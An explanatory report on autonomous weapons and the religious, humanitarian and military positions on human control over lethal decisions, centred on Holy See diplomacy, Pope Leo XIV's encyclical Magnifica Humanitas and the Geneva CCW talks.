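# Religious, Humanitarian and Military Positions on Human Control over AI Decisions to Kill

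## Autonomous weapons and the meaning of human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without anyone choosing each one. Navies have relied on such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and newer types circle over land in search of radars or vehicles. Governments have debated them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. In that time, the Catholic Church, other religious bodies, humanitarian organisations and armed forces have taken positions on how much control humans must have over a decision to kill. Nearly all of them endorse "human control", but they mean different things by it, which causes much of the disagreement over treaties and military doctrine.

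### What makes a weapon autonomous

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on how its strike is triggered, regardless of its appearance or sophistication. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes the mechanism in detail. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar emissions. Software or a simpler trigger compares the readings with a "target profile", a stored description of a type of target, such as the infrared signature of a military vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the ICRC adviser Neil Davison concludes that whoever activates the weapon cannot say which person or object it will hit, or exactly where and when.

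A weapon can fit this description without artificial intelligence. A landmine does, with a pressure fuse as its sensor and weight as its target profile. So do the radar-directed guns that defend warships and the "active protection systems" that destroy rockets fired at tanks.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, however far its pilot sits from the battlefield, because the pilot chooses what to fire at. This is still true if software flies the drone or keeps a missile locked on to an object that a person has already picked. An AI decision-support system also falls outside the definition, because it proposes targets or actions that a person then approves or rejects. A treaty on autonomous weapons alone would therefore not cover the software that helps draw up target lists, although some of the moral objections to autonomous weapons also apply to that software.

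States have not agreed on a legal definition of autonomous weapons, but the official definitions are similar. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) compares three of them, from the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, the ICRC, and the chair of the Geneva talks. All three describe a weapon that selects and engages targets without an operator's intervention. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft that states worked on in Geneva, added the verb "identify" and clarified that a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

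In September 2026 the states in the talks settled on a "working characterization". Before they adopted it, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put two understandings on record, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. The first was that a system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. The second was that attackers who have picked out a particular enemy formation have themselves chosen what to hit, but if they name only a class of objects and the system determines which members to strike, the weapon remains within the characterization.

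### One lorry, three attacks

Suppose that an armed force wants to destroy a lorry that carries a rocket launcher.

In the simplest case, an operator watches the road through a drone's camera, recognises the launcher and fires a guided missile. The operator chooses this lorry as the target shortly before impact. The information may be poor, such as a grainy picture or an old intelligence report, but it concerns this vehicle in this place. If a bus pulls up alongside, the operator may still have time to steer the missile away.

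With a decision-support system, software combines drone footage, intercepted signals and earlier reports, marks the lorry as a probable launcher and sends the result to an officer, who approves or rejects the strike. A person still decides on this particular lorry before anyone fires, but the officer did not find it and may see little more than a label and a score. An officer who opens the footage and checks it knows about as much as the operator with the camera, while one who hurries through a long list knows little beyond the software's output.

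The force could instead send a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until its sensors find a target, then dives on it. A commander might launch it into a zone ten kilometres across, for two hours, with a profile for launcher lorries. Before launch, the commander sets the category of target, the area, the period and how closely an object must match the profile. Nobody chooses the particular lorry that the munition hits. The commander knows what intelligence reported about the zone at the time of launch, but nobody checks before the strike whether villagers are standing next to the lorry or whether it is a launcher at all.

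One existing weapon of this last kind is the Harpy, a loitering munition from the Israeli company IAI. Sari describes it in *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point. The Harpy can fly to an area without prior intelligence on where any target is. It orbits, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent, it breaks off.

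According to Sari, an attacker verifying a target must gather information about it, assess how reliable that information is, classify the object in law, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one classified. The operator at the screen can complete all four steps before firing. With the Harpy, people classify enemy radars as lawful targets, assemble the signature library and set the threshold for a match, but the weapon carries out the remaining steps after launch. Sari points out that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object under the sensor is a launcher rather than an ice-cream van.

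### In the loop, on the loop

Soldiers and engineers say a human is "in the loop" when a weapon does not attack until a person acts, as with the operator and the officer above, and "on the loop" when it attacks unless a person stops it. The commander of a loitering munition with a video link and an abort button is on the loop, but is "out of the loop" if the link is cut.

Most autonomous weapons now in service are human-on-the-loop systems. The ICRC reports that operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene, and that many are fixed in place. It says armed forces generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. It also says these practices are eroding as armies buy loitering munitions for attack. A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous under the definition, because its operator can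 veto a strike but does not choose it.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position but not how much control that person has. An officer in the loop who has a few seconds to judge a coloured box on a screen may have less control than a commander on the loop who has first made sure that the sea around the ship is empty. For that reason, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) listed several types of control in a joint report of June 2020, which Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* summarises for a military readership. One type limits the weapon's targets, the area it covers and how long it operates. Others control the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out, or let a person supervise the weapon and switch it off. The two organisations held that human control requires a combination of these, and that the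 user must understand both the weapon and the place where it will operate.

So two governments can sign the same sentence about human control and have different weapons in mind. The commander with the loitering munition does not have control if it means that a person approves each target, but may have it if it means that a person sets limits on area, time and type of target, provided the limits are tight enough. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) had already recorded broad agreement among government experts that humans must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, and noted that it was less clear what the words required.

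Ten years later, diplomats still meant different things by "human control". At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate called human control an important element in compliance with the law and said states should decide for themselves what form it takes. The Austrian delegate said humans must always remain in control and warned against a myriad of national interpretations. A week earlier, Türkiye had told the experts that "control" should not be read as constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that does not require a person to approve each target. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, Washington sought flexibility on that point.

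Humanitarian and military positions partly overlap, though. The ICRC does not ask that a person approve every strike on a missile or a radar. It accepts control through limits, but wants them much narrower than the large military powers do. It also insists that users be able to foresee what the weapon will do, and the agreed text was weakened on this point. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) credits the September report with affirming that the law requires human control and judgement, but records that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were dropped after Russia, the United States and others pressed for changes. Those references matter more to human control than they may seem to, because a commander cannot set sensible limits on a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

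### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers autonomous weapons as it covers rifles. Three of its rules carry most of the argument.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. They also may not attack soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Recognising a uniform is not enough to apply this rule. The ICRC points out that a civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target for as long as that lasts. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder it. The white flag is also ambiguous, because Belgium and France read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate.

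Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attacking a launcher lorry may be proportionate on an empty road but disproportionate outside a clinic, and there is no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to spare civilians, including verifying the target, choosing the weapon and timing with care, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

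According to the ICRC, the commander of the loitering munition must do all this at activation, because no human acts afterwards. The commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the zone and at any time in the two hours, will be lawful. This is possible only under strict limits, so the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while may be back in civilian service when the weapon finds it. The ICRC wants no autonomous weapons used against people at all, since a fighter can pass from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

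Sari thinks the ICRC's rule cannot work as stated, because the duty to verify applies to a particular object and there is no particular object yet when the weapon is activated. Taken strictly, the rule would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. Sari's own options also have drawbacks. The weapon could hand the decision back to a person before it strikes, but this would slow it down and defeat much of its purpose. The system could make the assessment itself, but it is widely agreed that current technology cannot assess proportionality. Or the weapon could break off its attack whenever harm to civilians or their property is expected, which would make it significantly less useful.

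Sari seems to be right on the logic, but the two views are closer in practice than the dispute suggests. The type of target and its location matter more than the choice between "control" and "judgment". There is little to verify after launch when the target is an air-defence radar transmitting in an empty desert, but nearly everything to verify when it is a lorry in a village.

The Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, matters more to religious and ethical argument than to targeting manuals. Where the treaties contain no specific rule, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of principles of international law derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". All four Geneva Conventions of 1949 include versions of it. Lawyers dispute whether the clause can outlaw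 a weapon by itself or only guides the reading of other rules. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, a paper from L'Osservatorio, an Italian research centre on civilian victims of war, links the clause to humanitarian agencies' concerns about lost human agency, lost dignity and weakened moral responsibility. The ICRC set aside both the clause and the ethical concerns in its 2025 legal paper, so its case there does not depend on them.

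### Where states argue about it

The CCW restricts or bans certain conventional weapons through separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a single country can prevent agreement, as the Afghan news agency Khaama Press notes. In 2013 they took up "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the term used in these talks, and later handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts. In November 2026 their review conference extended the group's work by two years but did not give it a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

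The other forum is the United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions do not bind governments, but a majority can open treaty negotiations even if a minority objects. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots named the Assembly before the conference as an alternative if consensus failed. The drawback is that the states with the most advanced weapons can stay away.

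The Catholic Church takes part in this diplomacy through the Holy See, its central government, which can sign treaties and exchange ambassadors in its own right under international law. The choice of forum affects the Church directly because the Holy See has full standing in the CCW but is only an observer at the United Nations. It can speak in the General Assembly but not vote, and Independent Catholic News (2025) gives its envoy in Geneva, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the title of Permanent Observer. In the CCW, its consent counts for as much as Russia's. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2019) lists it as a party to the convention and to the protocols on landmines and explosive remnants of war, and the Holy See reported under the landmine protocol as a "High Contracting Party" in 2006.

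Four broad positions have formed on these questions, with a good deal of variety inside each.

| Position | What human control requires | What the law should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic | A human being, never a machine, makes the decision to take a life | Binding treaty, with a moratorium until states conclude one |
| Other religious | Often the same moral demand, voiced by church councils, scholars and interfaith groups with no common authority | Ban or binding limits, among most bodies that have taken a position |
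| Secular humanitarian | Users can foresee and limit the weapon's effects; no autonomous attacks on people | Treaty that bans unpredictable and anti-personnel systems and restricts the rest |
| Military | Commanders exercise judgement through orders, testing and limits on use; approval of each target is not always necessary | Existing law and national rules suffice, in the view of the United States and Russia; other governments accept new rules |

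## What the Catholic Church asks of governments and weapon makers

Vatican diplomats have spoken in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. The Holy See has since moved from a general unease about machines in war to a list of demands covering weapon design, communication links and record-keeping. These demands appear in documents of very different authority. An encyclical is among the most authoritative texts a pope can publish, and Catholics owe it serious assent even though it rarely defines dogma. Papal speeches, the pope's yearly peace message and notes from Vatican departments rank lower. The Holy See's diplomats use their statements to tell other governments what it wants from them, and these are not Church teaching in the strict sense. Most of the exact demands are in the diplomatic statements, so a Catholic officer or engineer who wants practical rules has to read them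 as well as the encyclical, which gives principles.

### From unease to a call for a ban

On 13 May 2014 Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative at the United Nations in Geneva, told a meeting of experts that he was concerned about a growing "dehumanization of warfare", according to Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014). Another Vatican representative, quoted in Glatz's *Vatican official*, asked governments to ban fully autonomous lethal weapons before they became a reality, arguing that they could irreversibly change the nature of war and detach it from human agency. States agree more easily to ban weapons in advance, since no army has to give anything up. That opportunity has largely passed, because loitering munitions such as the Harpy already exist.

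In 2021 the Holy See argued from law as well as ethics. Arocho (2021) reported its claim that lethal autonomous weapons violate international treaties because they endanger innocent civilians. In December, at the CCW's previous review conference, the Holy See submitted a working paper on how to turn ethical concerns into rules and called for adequate, meaningful and consistent human supervision. Monsignor John Putzer, the chargé d'affaires of its Geneva mission, told delegates that the Holy See was disappointed with the results of the expert talks. *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (Vatican News, 2021) attributed the slow progress to resistance from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia.

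Pope Francis devoted his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 to artificial intelligence and asked for a binding treaty on AI as a whole. On weapons he asked for proper human oversight, as his diplomats had. He went further on 14 June, when he urged the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he told them. A speech to politicians carries little weight as Church teaching, but Vatican officials have repeated that sentence ever since.

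Archbishop Balestrero had already asked the Geneva experts in March for strict ethical oversight, as Merlo (2024) reported in *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*. On 26 August he quoted Francis to them and called for a "solid legally binding instrument", with an immediate moratorium on development and use until states conclude one (Balestrero, 2024, *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*). The headline of the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* indicates that the Holy See had asked for a pause before. A moratorium on development would bind manufacturers and laboratories as well as armed forces, and a moratorium on use would stop armies from using weapons they already own. Balestrero did not say how anyone would check compliance, or how long the moratorium should last if treaty talks never finished.

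The rest of his statement was more accommodating than the call for a ban. He supported the chair's effort to identify weapons wholly or partly incompatible with existing law, so that states could prohibit or restrict them accordingly. That approach could allow some autonomous weapons under limits. He also welcomed the phrases "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the draft text, but asked for more clarity and a common understanding of both.

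The Holy See Mission to the United Nations in New York supported the Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026 and asked states to show restraint in the meantime. His proposed treaty would prohibit weapons that function "without human control or oversight", an aim the Mission strongly welcomed in another statement. This aim is narrower than Francis's. Operators supervise almost all the autonomous weapons now in service, so a ban on unsupervised ones would not cover most of them.

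The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note from its departments for doctrine and for culture and education, gave the position a fuller basis in doctrine. The departments wrote it mainly for people who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. On weapons, they repeated Francis's appeal to the G7 and asked for nothing further. They added an account of the limits of machines, including the judgement that AI cannot currently replicate moral discernment.

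### The encyclical

Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, wrote in his December 2025 peace message that AI-driven weapons had "worsened the tragedy" of armed conflicts. He also warned that political and military leaders increasingly "shirk responsibility" by delegating decisions about life and death to machines, as Payne reports in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*.

US policy was moving the other way. In a January 2026 memo on a new AI strategy, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed services to build AI and autonomy more fully into military planning. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that industry leaders reluctant to help the Pentagon with autonomous weapons had begun to face threats. In February Monsignor Daniel Pacho, speaking for the Holy See at the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, asked states to establish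 the moratorium at once.

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, on 15 May 2026 and released it on 25 May. The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’* notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour. It is the most authoritative Catholic text on autonomous weapons, though it also covers data and work. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons*, Leo warns of "increasingly autonomous weapons systems practically beyond human reach to govern effectively". JURIST, a legal news service, describes an encyclical as authoritative guidance on how doctrine applies to political, social or ethical questions. It does not legally bind defence ministries or arms companies, and any influence it has on them comes through the consciences of the people who work there.

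In paragraph 199 Leo gives criteria for judging the use of AI in war. A human being must remain responsible, people must have time to exercise judgement, and civilians must be protected. None of these depends on how a weapon is triggered, so they also apply to decision-support software. An officer who goes through a long list of suspected rocket launchers and approves each in a few seconds is "in the loop", but does not have the time for judgement that Leo asks for.

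Paragraph 200 contains his requirements, which the US Conference of Catholic Bishops summarises in the USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*:

- A human person must always be accountable, with a clear chain of responsibility, so that others can trace who decided what.
- Nobody may delegate lethal force to automated processes. It must stay under self-aware, responsible human control.
- The nations must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

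The requirements are addressed to different groups. Traceability depends largely on manufacturers, because investigators cannot reconstruct a decision if the system keeps no usable record of it. Commanders and the governments that write their rules are responsible for control over lethal force. Only states acting together can meet the third requirement, which calls for a "framework", a looser term than "treaty". The Holy See's diplomats had already asked for a treaty, and did so again in November.

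Leo spoke about weapons again on 30 October 2026, when he received participants in a Vatican conference on the future of AI. According to El Diario de Sonora's *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales* (2026), he asked the countries about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps to ban lethal autonomous weapons and complained that too little was being done to regulate the technology. Such an address has less authority than the encyclical, but in it Leo was more direct about what he wanted from the Geneva meeting.

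Leo also objected to proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality. He thought this could hide human responsibility and leave injured people to deal with a faceless entity. If a government could treat a targeting system as a legal person, for example, the manufacturer and the commander might each try to blame the system. Leo wanted independent oversight and clear means of accountability, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

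### The position paper of November 2026

The Holy See made its most detailed demands in a position paper dated 19 November 2026, the day before the Geneva review conference closed. The Holy See submitted the paper as a party to the CCW, and the conference files list it as working paper 10, which does not bind other states. Its diplomats drew on the encyclical for support, and InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) describes this papal backing as the new element in a position the Holy See has held for more than a decade.

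The Holy See started from the experts' final report, which the group had adopted by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a UN meeting transcript. In the Holy See's view, the report proved that states already agreed on a good deal, and it was time to turn that agreement into working rules. Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) records that the Holy See asked for a "legally binding agreement" and, until then, a moratorium.

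As part of that moratorium, the Holy See wants a "clear and specific prohibition" on systems that target human beings and on systems "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. InfoVaticana interprets the proposal as a pause now, followed by a treaty that would ban these two groups and regulate other autonomous weapons.

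The Holy See's proposed ban on targeting people matches what the ICRC asks for. Its clause on accidental casualties is stricter than current law, where the proportionality rule lets a commander weigh a bystander's probable death against the military advantage. Under the Holy See's wording, an expected accidental death would be enough to ban the weapon, whatever the advantage. Read literally, the clause would ban almost any explosive weapon with autonomous targeting that an army might use near people. Negotiators would have to settle how probable the casualties must be, and whether the test applies to the weapon in general or to each place an army intends to use it.

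Most of the practical demands, as reported in a Vatican News account carried by RIIAL, a Catholic computer network in Latin America, concern control. Whoever authorises the use of force must consider the context, the limits of the system and the foreseeable consequences. The means of control must also keep working when communications degrade, which matters for a loitering munition whose abort button depends on a video link. A designer could comply by making the munition break off its attack whenever it loses contact. Another might argue that limits on area, time and target are a form of control that jamming cannot remove, but only the first design keeps a person able to intervene.

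The Holy See also says that speed must not become the supreme criterion. Screens and procedures must give the people in charge a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse to use force. Its diplomats add that nominal supervision is not real control when operations move too fast for anyone to intervene. This goes well beyond the Secretary-General's 2024 formula, under which some form of "oversight" might have been enough. The demand applies most naturally to decision-support software, since a loitering munition that has found its target makes no recommendation to anyone. It also affects how companies design such software. A display that shows an officer only a label, a score and an "approve" button would hardly satisfy it, because the officer would have no basis for questioning the label.

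The people who design, train, authorise and use these systems must answer for them. To enforce this and its other requirements, the Holy See asks for documented roles, system records and operational logs. An investigator could use these to find out what the officer saw, how long the officer looked at it, and whether anyone ever rejected a recommendation. Logs would not settle how to divide the blame between an engineer and a commander, but without them the question could not be argued on evidence.

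The Holy See bases these demands on ethics as well as law. It considers compliance with international humanitarian law indispensable, but thinks compliance leaves open whether anyone may delegate lethal force to machines. It cites the Martens clause for the principle that conduct can offend the public conscience without breaking an express rule. It also warns of technical dangers from self-learning systems, programming errors, biased data, cyberattacks, and clashes between opposing algorithms that could escalate uncontrollably.

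The paper also revives a 2021 Vatican proposal for an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence. The Holy See suggests that states study creating a body to oversee the peaceful use of AI, modelled on the institutions that oversee activities in outer space. The comparison implies modest powers, since the United Nations committee on outer space has no inspectors.

### What the Church does not reject

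None of this means that the Church opposes all military AI. In paragraph 183 of the encyclical, Leo accepts AI that helps to protect civilians. In November the diplomats gave examples, including early-warning systems and the verification of arms-control agreements. Both Leo and the diplomats speak of "disarming" AI, which the diplomats said does not mean opposing progress. A program that scans satellite images for a hidden missile site, or warns a town of an incoming rocket, could therefore be acceptable. But the same image-recognition software could also help compile a list of targets, so any limit has to apply to uses of the technology rather than kinds of software.

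In paragraph 198 Leo also leaves room for developers to build sound values into AI systems. Under the second requirement of paragraph 200, however, manufacturers cannot treat this as permission to sell a weapon with an ethical module that decides when to fire. Good training may make a system safer for people to use, but on Leo's terms a person must still control the lethal force.

In the November paper, the Holy See asked that every decision to take a life be made by a person who can answer for it. A government can accept this without giving up its army, and the paper did not question armed defence. In the same week Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Sofia, said that Leo considered just war theory, the tradition on when and how war may be fought, to be outdated. InfoVaticana observes that the diplomats stayed out of that debate.

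### Where the demands are imprecise

Ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles are the clearest difficulty for the Church's position. Crews rely on these autonomous weapons because a missile arrives too quickly for a person to judge it. The guns seem to fail the criterion of time in paragraph 199, and a sailor with two seconds to press a stop button exercises only nominal supervision by the standard of the November paper. Yet these guns save lives, and one that fires at a missile over open sea does not target people and is not expected to kill anyone by accident. The treaty that the Holy See wants would probably regulate them rather than ban them.

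It is less clear whether the moratorium would cover defences against incoming munitions, because it applies to the development and use of all "lethal" autonomous weapons, and states have not agreed on a legal definition of those. A diplomat could say that a gun built to hit missiles is not lethal. But it might well be lethal under the Geneva chair's test of capability, since many guns that can hit a missile can also hit an aircraft with a pilot in it. The Holy See could remove the doubt by expressly exempting weapons that attack only incoming munitions, and governments that depend on such defences would have good reason to ask for this before they agreed to a moratorium.

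It is also unclear whether the ban the Holy See seeks on "systems that target human beings" would cover weapons aimed at crewed vehicles. A munition whose target profile is a tank will usually kill the crew. The attacker expects those deaths, but the weapon does not select the crew as people. The ICRC would allow such an attack within strict limits. The Holy See would allow it too if the phrase means only systems that recognise a human body or face. If the phrase covers any weapon whose normal use kills people, the ban would extend to most autonomous weapons built for attack.

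Church documents also differ on what the human should do. In his October address Leo said that certain decisions must never pass to AI, and then asked that decisions affecting life, liberty and the use of force remain under effective, informed and responsible supervision. A supervisor can stop a strike without having decided on it. The encyclical's rule against delegating lethal force suggests that a person should choose each target. The November paper's rule on authorisation, which refers to context, limits and foreseeable consequences, could also be met by a commander who approves a loitering munition for a strip of empty desert and lets it find the enemy radar. The Church has not yet said whether that commander has decided to kill the radar's crew or has handed the decision to the munition.

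## Why the Church holds that a machine may not decide to kill

Whether a commander who launches a loitering munition has decided to kill the people it hits depends on what a decision is, and Catholic teaching has a fairly definite view of that. In paragraph 198 of his encyclical, Leo XIV takes up the idea of "artificial moral agents", machines that would make moral choices for themselves. He denies that a system with sound values built into it judges as a person does. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, the doctrinal note of January 2025, contains the longer account of human and machine intelligence behind this view. Put together in steps, the argument runs:

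1. A decision to kill someone is a moral judgement, which technical skill alone cannot settle.
2. Moral judgement takes conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person.
3. Machines only calculate. They have no conscience, bear no responsibility and recognise nobody as a person.
4. A machine therefore cannot make the judgement that killing requires.
5. Nobody may kill without that judgement, or arrange for a killing to happen without it.
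6. So nobody may entrust the decision to a machine.

The fifth step is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it. People rely on many devices that have no understanding or conscience, such as smoke alarms, and no one objects to them for that reason. The Church therefore has to hold that killing is different, and that each killing is permissible only if someone judges it.

### The theology behind the premises

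Catholics believe that God made every human being in his own image. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on AI, concludes from this that a person's worth does not depend on skill, achievement or success, and that an unconscious patient has as much worth as anyone else. It warns against valuing people by the work they can perform. The warning is about AI in general, but it applies well to target profiles. On the Catholic view, an attacker ought to hesitate because the soldier is a person of the same worth as the attacker, even if the attacker then fires. A profile that describes the soldier by heat, shape and movement leaves this out.

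In Catholic teaching, conscience is a person's own judgement about whether a particular act is right. The departments describe it as a call to love, to do good and to avoid evil, and say that only human beings are self-aware enough to hear and follow it. They regard a moral agent as someone who acts freely and accepts the consequences. A weapon that an army scraps after a wrongful strike has not accepted the consequences.

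The departments also mention prudence, which the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas described as the virtue that applies general principles to particular circumstances. An officer may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but needs prudence to decide whether to hit a particular lorry beside a clinic at a particular hour. It is hard for a commander to exercise this virtue when judging a whole class of objects before launch. Sari finds a similar difficulty in the legal duty to verify a target.

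The claim that machines only calculate comes from the note's account of the word "intelligence". Engineers call a system intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it arrives at them. The departments think human intelligence belongs to the whole person and grows through a body, emotions, relationships and a personal history. They think training on data cannot replace this, even if the data record human experience. Leo agrees in an earlier passage of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he writes that AI systems can simulate empathy but "do not understand what they produce".

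This claim is partly about present technology and partly about any possible technology. The departments wrote that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open whether future AI could. But they also wrote of "inherent limitations" and held that full moral causality belongs only to persons. A permanent bar needs this stronger claim, because if the Church objected only to the limits of current AI, it would have to reconsider whenever the software improved.

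Pope Francis, whom the departments quote, said that a machine makes a "technical choice" among possibilities, using set criteria or statistical inference, while human beings can also decide in their hearts. A loitering munition that picks one lorry out of three has made a technical choice. On this account, a machine cannot decide to kill, but its technical choice can take the place of a decision. The Church objects when this happens, because a man then dies without anyone having judged whether he should.

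Someone who does not believe in God can accept much of this argument. Under the law of war, killing is already a matter for judgement, because the law has no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. Few engineers would claim that today's target-recognition software has a conscience. Many secular philosophers hold that people have a worth that others must respect, and the departments present human rights as common ground.

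The claim that no machine could ever have one is harder to accept. The Church's reasons include the belief that humans have a spiritual soul, and someone who thinks the mind is a process that the right hardware could run will see this as only a practical limit. Someone who cares mainly about how many innocent people die may object to the fifth step, and prefer an accurate calculation to a poor human judgement.

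The argument also sets a standard for people. An officer who approves a list of targets without reading it has formally made the decision, but has not exercised conscience or recognised anyone. Leo's demand that people have time to judge follows from the same premises as his bar on machines deciding to kill.

### Two arguments from consequences

Leo is also concerned about how autonomous weapons affect war, and these concerns would matter even if machines could judge.

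*Magnifica Humanitas* (paragraph 197) repeats the Holy See's observation that autonomous weapons are increasingly easy to deploy, which makes war more "feasible" and less subject to human control. It argues that this violates the principle that force is a last resort in legitimate self-defence. The worry is that a government that can send machines instead of its own soldiers has less reason to keep negotiating.

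Taken alone, this argument supports limits on any technology that makes it easier to attack, including remotely piloted drones. It gives no reason to forbid a ship's gun that only shoots down missiles. It also depends on the factual claim that autonomous weapons make war more likely, and would be weaker if that were false. Leo draws a suitably modest conclusion in that paragraph, asking for the strictest ethical constraints on military AI and for states to avoid an arms race. The Vatican departments had already called for the "highest levels of ethical scrutiny" of AI in armaments, in a passage quoted in Religion News Service's *Pope Leo begins to update 'just war' theory* (2026).

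The Church's other argument from consequences is that autonomy makes it hard to establish who is at fault when something goes wrong. The Vatican departments say this is because deep neural networks can solve complex problems, but people struggle to see how the networks reached their answers. The departments still hold that whoever uses AI for a task and acts on the results remains responsible for the power they delegated. As a remedy, they propose accountability at every stage of the decision.

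Without giving up its autonomous weapons, a defence ministry could meet much of the demand for accountability by naming an officer to answer for every strike, preserving the system's records and compensating the families of people killed by mistake. By itself, the accountability argument supports traceability and clear liability. It also applies to decision-support software, since an officer may approve a target without being able to explain why the software proposed it.

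Of the Church's three arguments, only the one from moral judgement leads to a ban on machine killing as such. It would still hold if autonomous weapons did not make war more likely and investigators could trace every strike to a named person. But its premises are the most disputed, so the Church has practical reasons to make the other two arguments as well. Diplomats who reject Catholic teaching on the soul can still vote for a rule on record-keeping, for example.

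### The dispute over just war

Leo appeals to last resort, a condition of just war theory, five paragraphs after he seems to discard the theory. Augustine laid the theory's foundations in the fifth century. Aquinas later gave three conditions for going to war, which National Catholic Register's *From Augustine to Auschwitz* lists as legitimate public authority, just cause and right intention. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, adds last resort, proportionality and a real prospect of success. The theory also governs conduct during war, above all by protecting noncombatants.

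In paragraph 192, Leo writes that just war theory has too often been used to justify any kind of war and "is now outdated", though he upholds "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". Three days after publication, McElwee (2026) wrote for Reuters that the pope had "repudiated" a teaching at least fifteen centuries old. Pax Christi USA (2026), part of a Catholic peace movement, welcomed the line as a shift in a debate that had divided Catholics for decades.

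The sentence appeared during a war with Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked on 28 February. American politicians, including Vice President JD Vance, had answered Leo's criticism by bringing up just war theory. On 6 June Leo told journalists on his plane that the theory came from centuries when people could not imagine today's weapons, according to OPB's *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'* (2026). As the headline indicates, he still used the theory's vocabulary to condemn the war.

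Leo's critics think this shows that he still needs just war theory. Catholic Culture's *No, the just-war tradition is not 'outdated'* argues that if nations may defend themselves, someone has to distinguish justified military action from unjustified, and that this is the theory's purpose. The article adds that Leo himself uses just war reasoning when he discusses autonomous weapons. Father Gerald Murray, a canon lawyer in New York, objects to the word "outdated" because the truth of a moral principle does not depend on the date. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo defends military service as a 'noble mission'* quotes him as calling the word a roundabout way of saying that the theory is bad. Word on Fire's *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory* (2026) calls it ironic that a pope from the Augustinian order should depart from Augustine.

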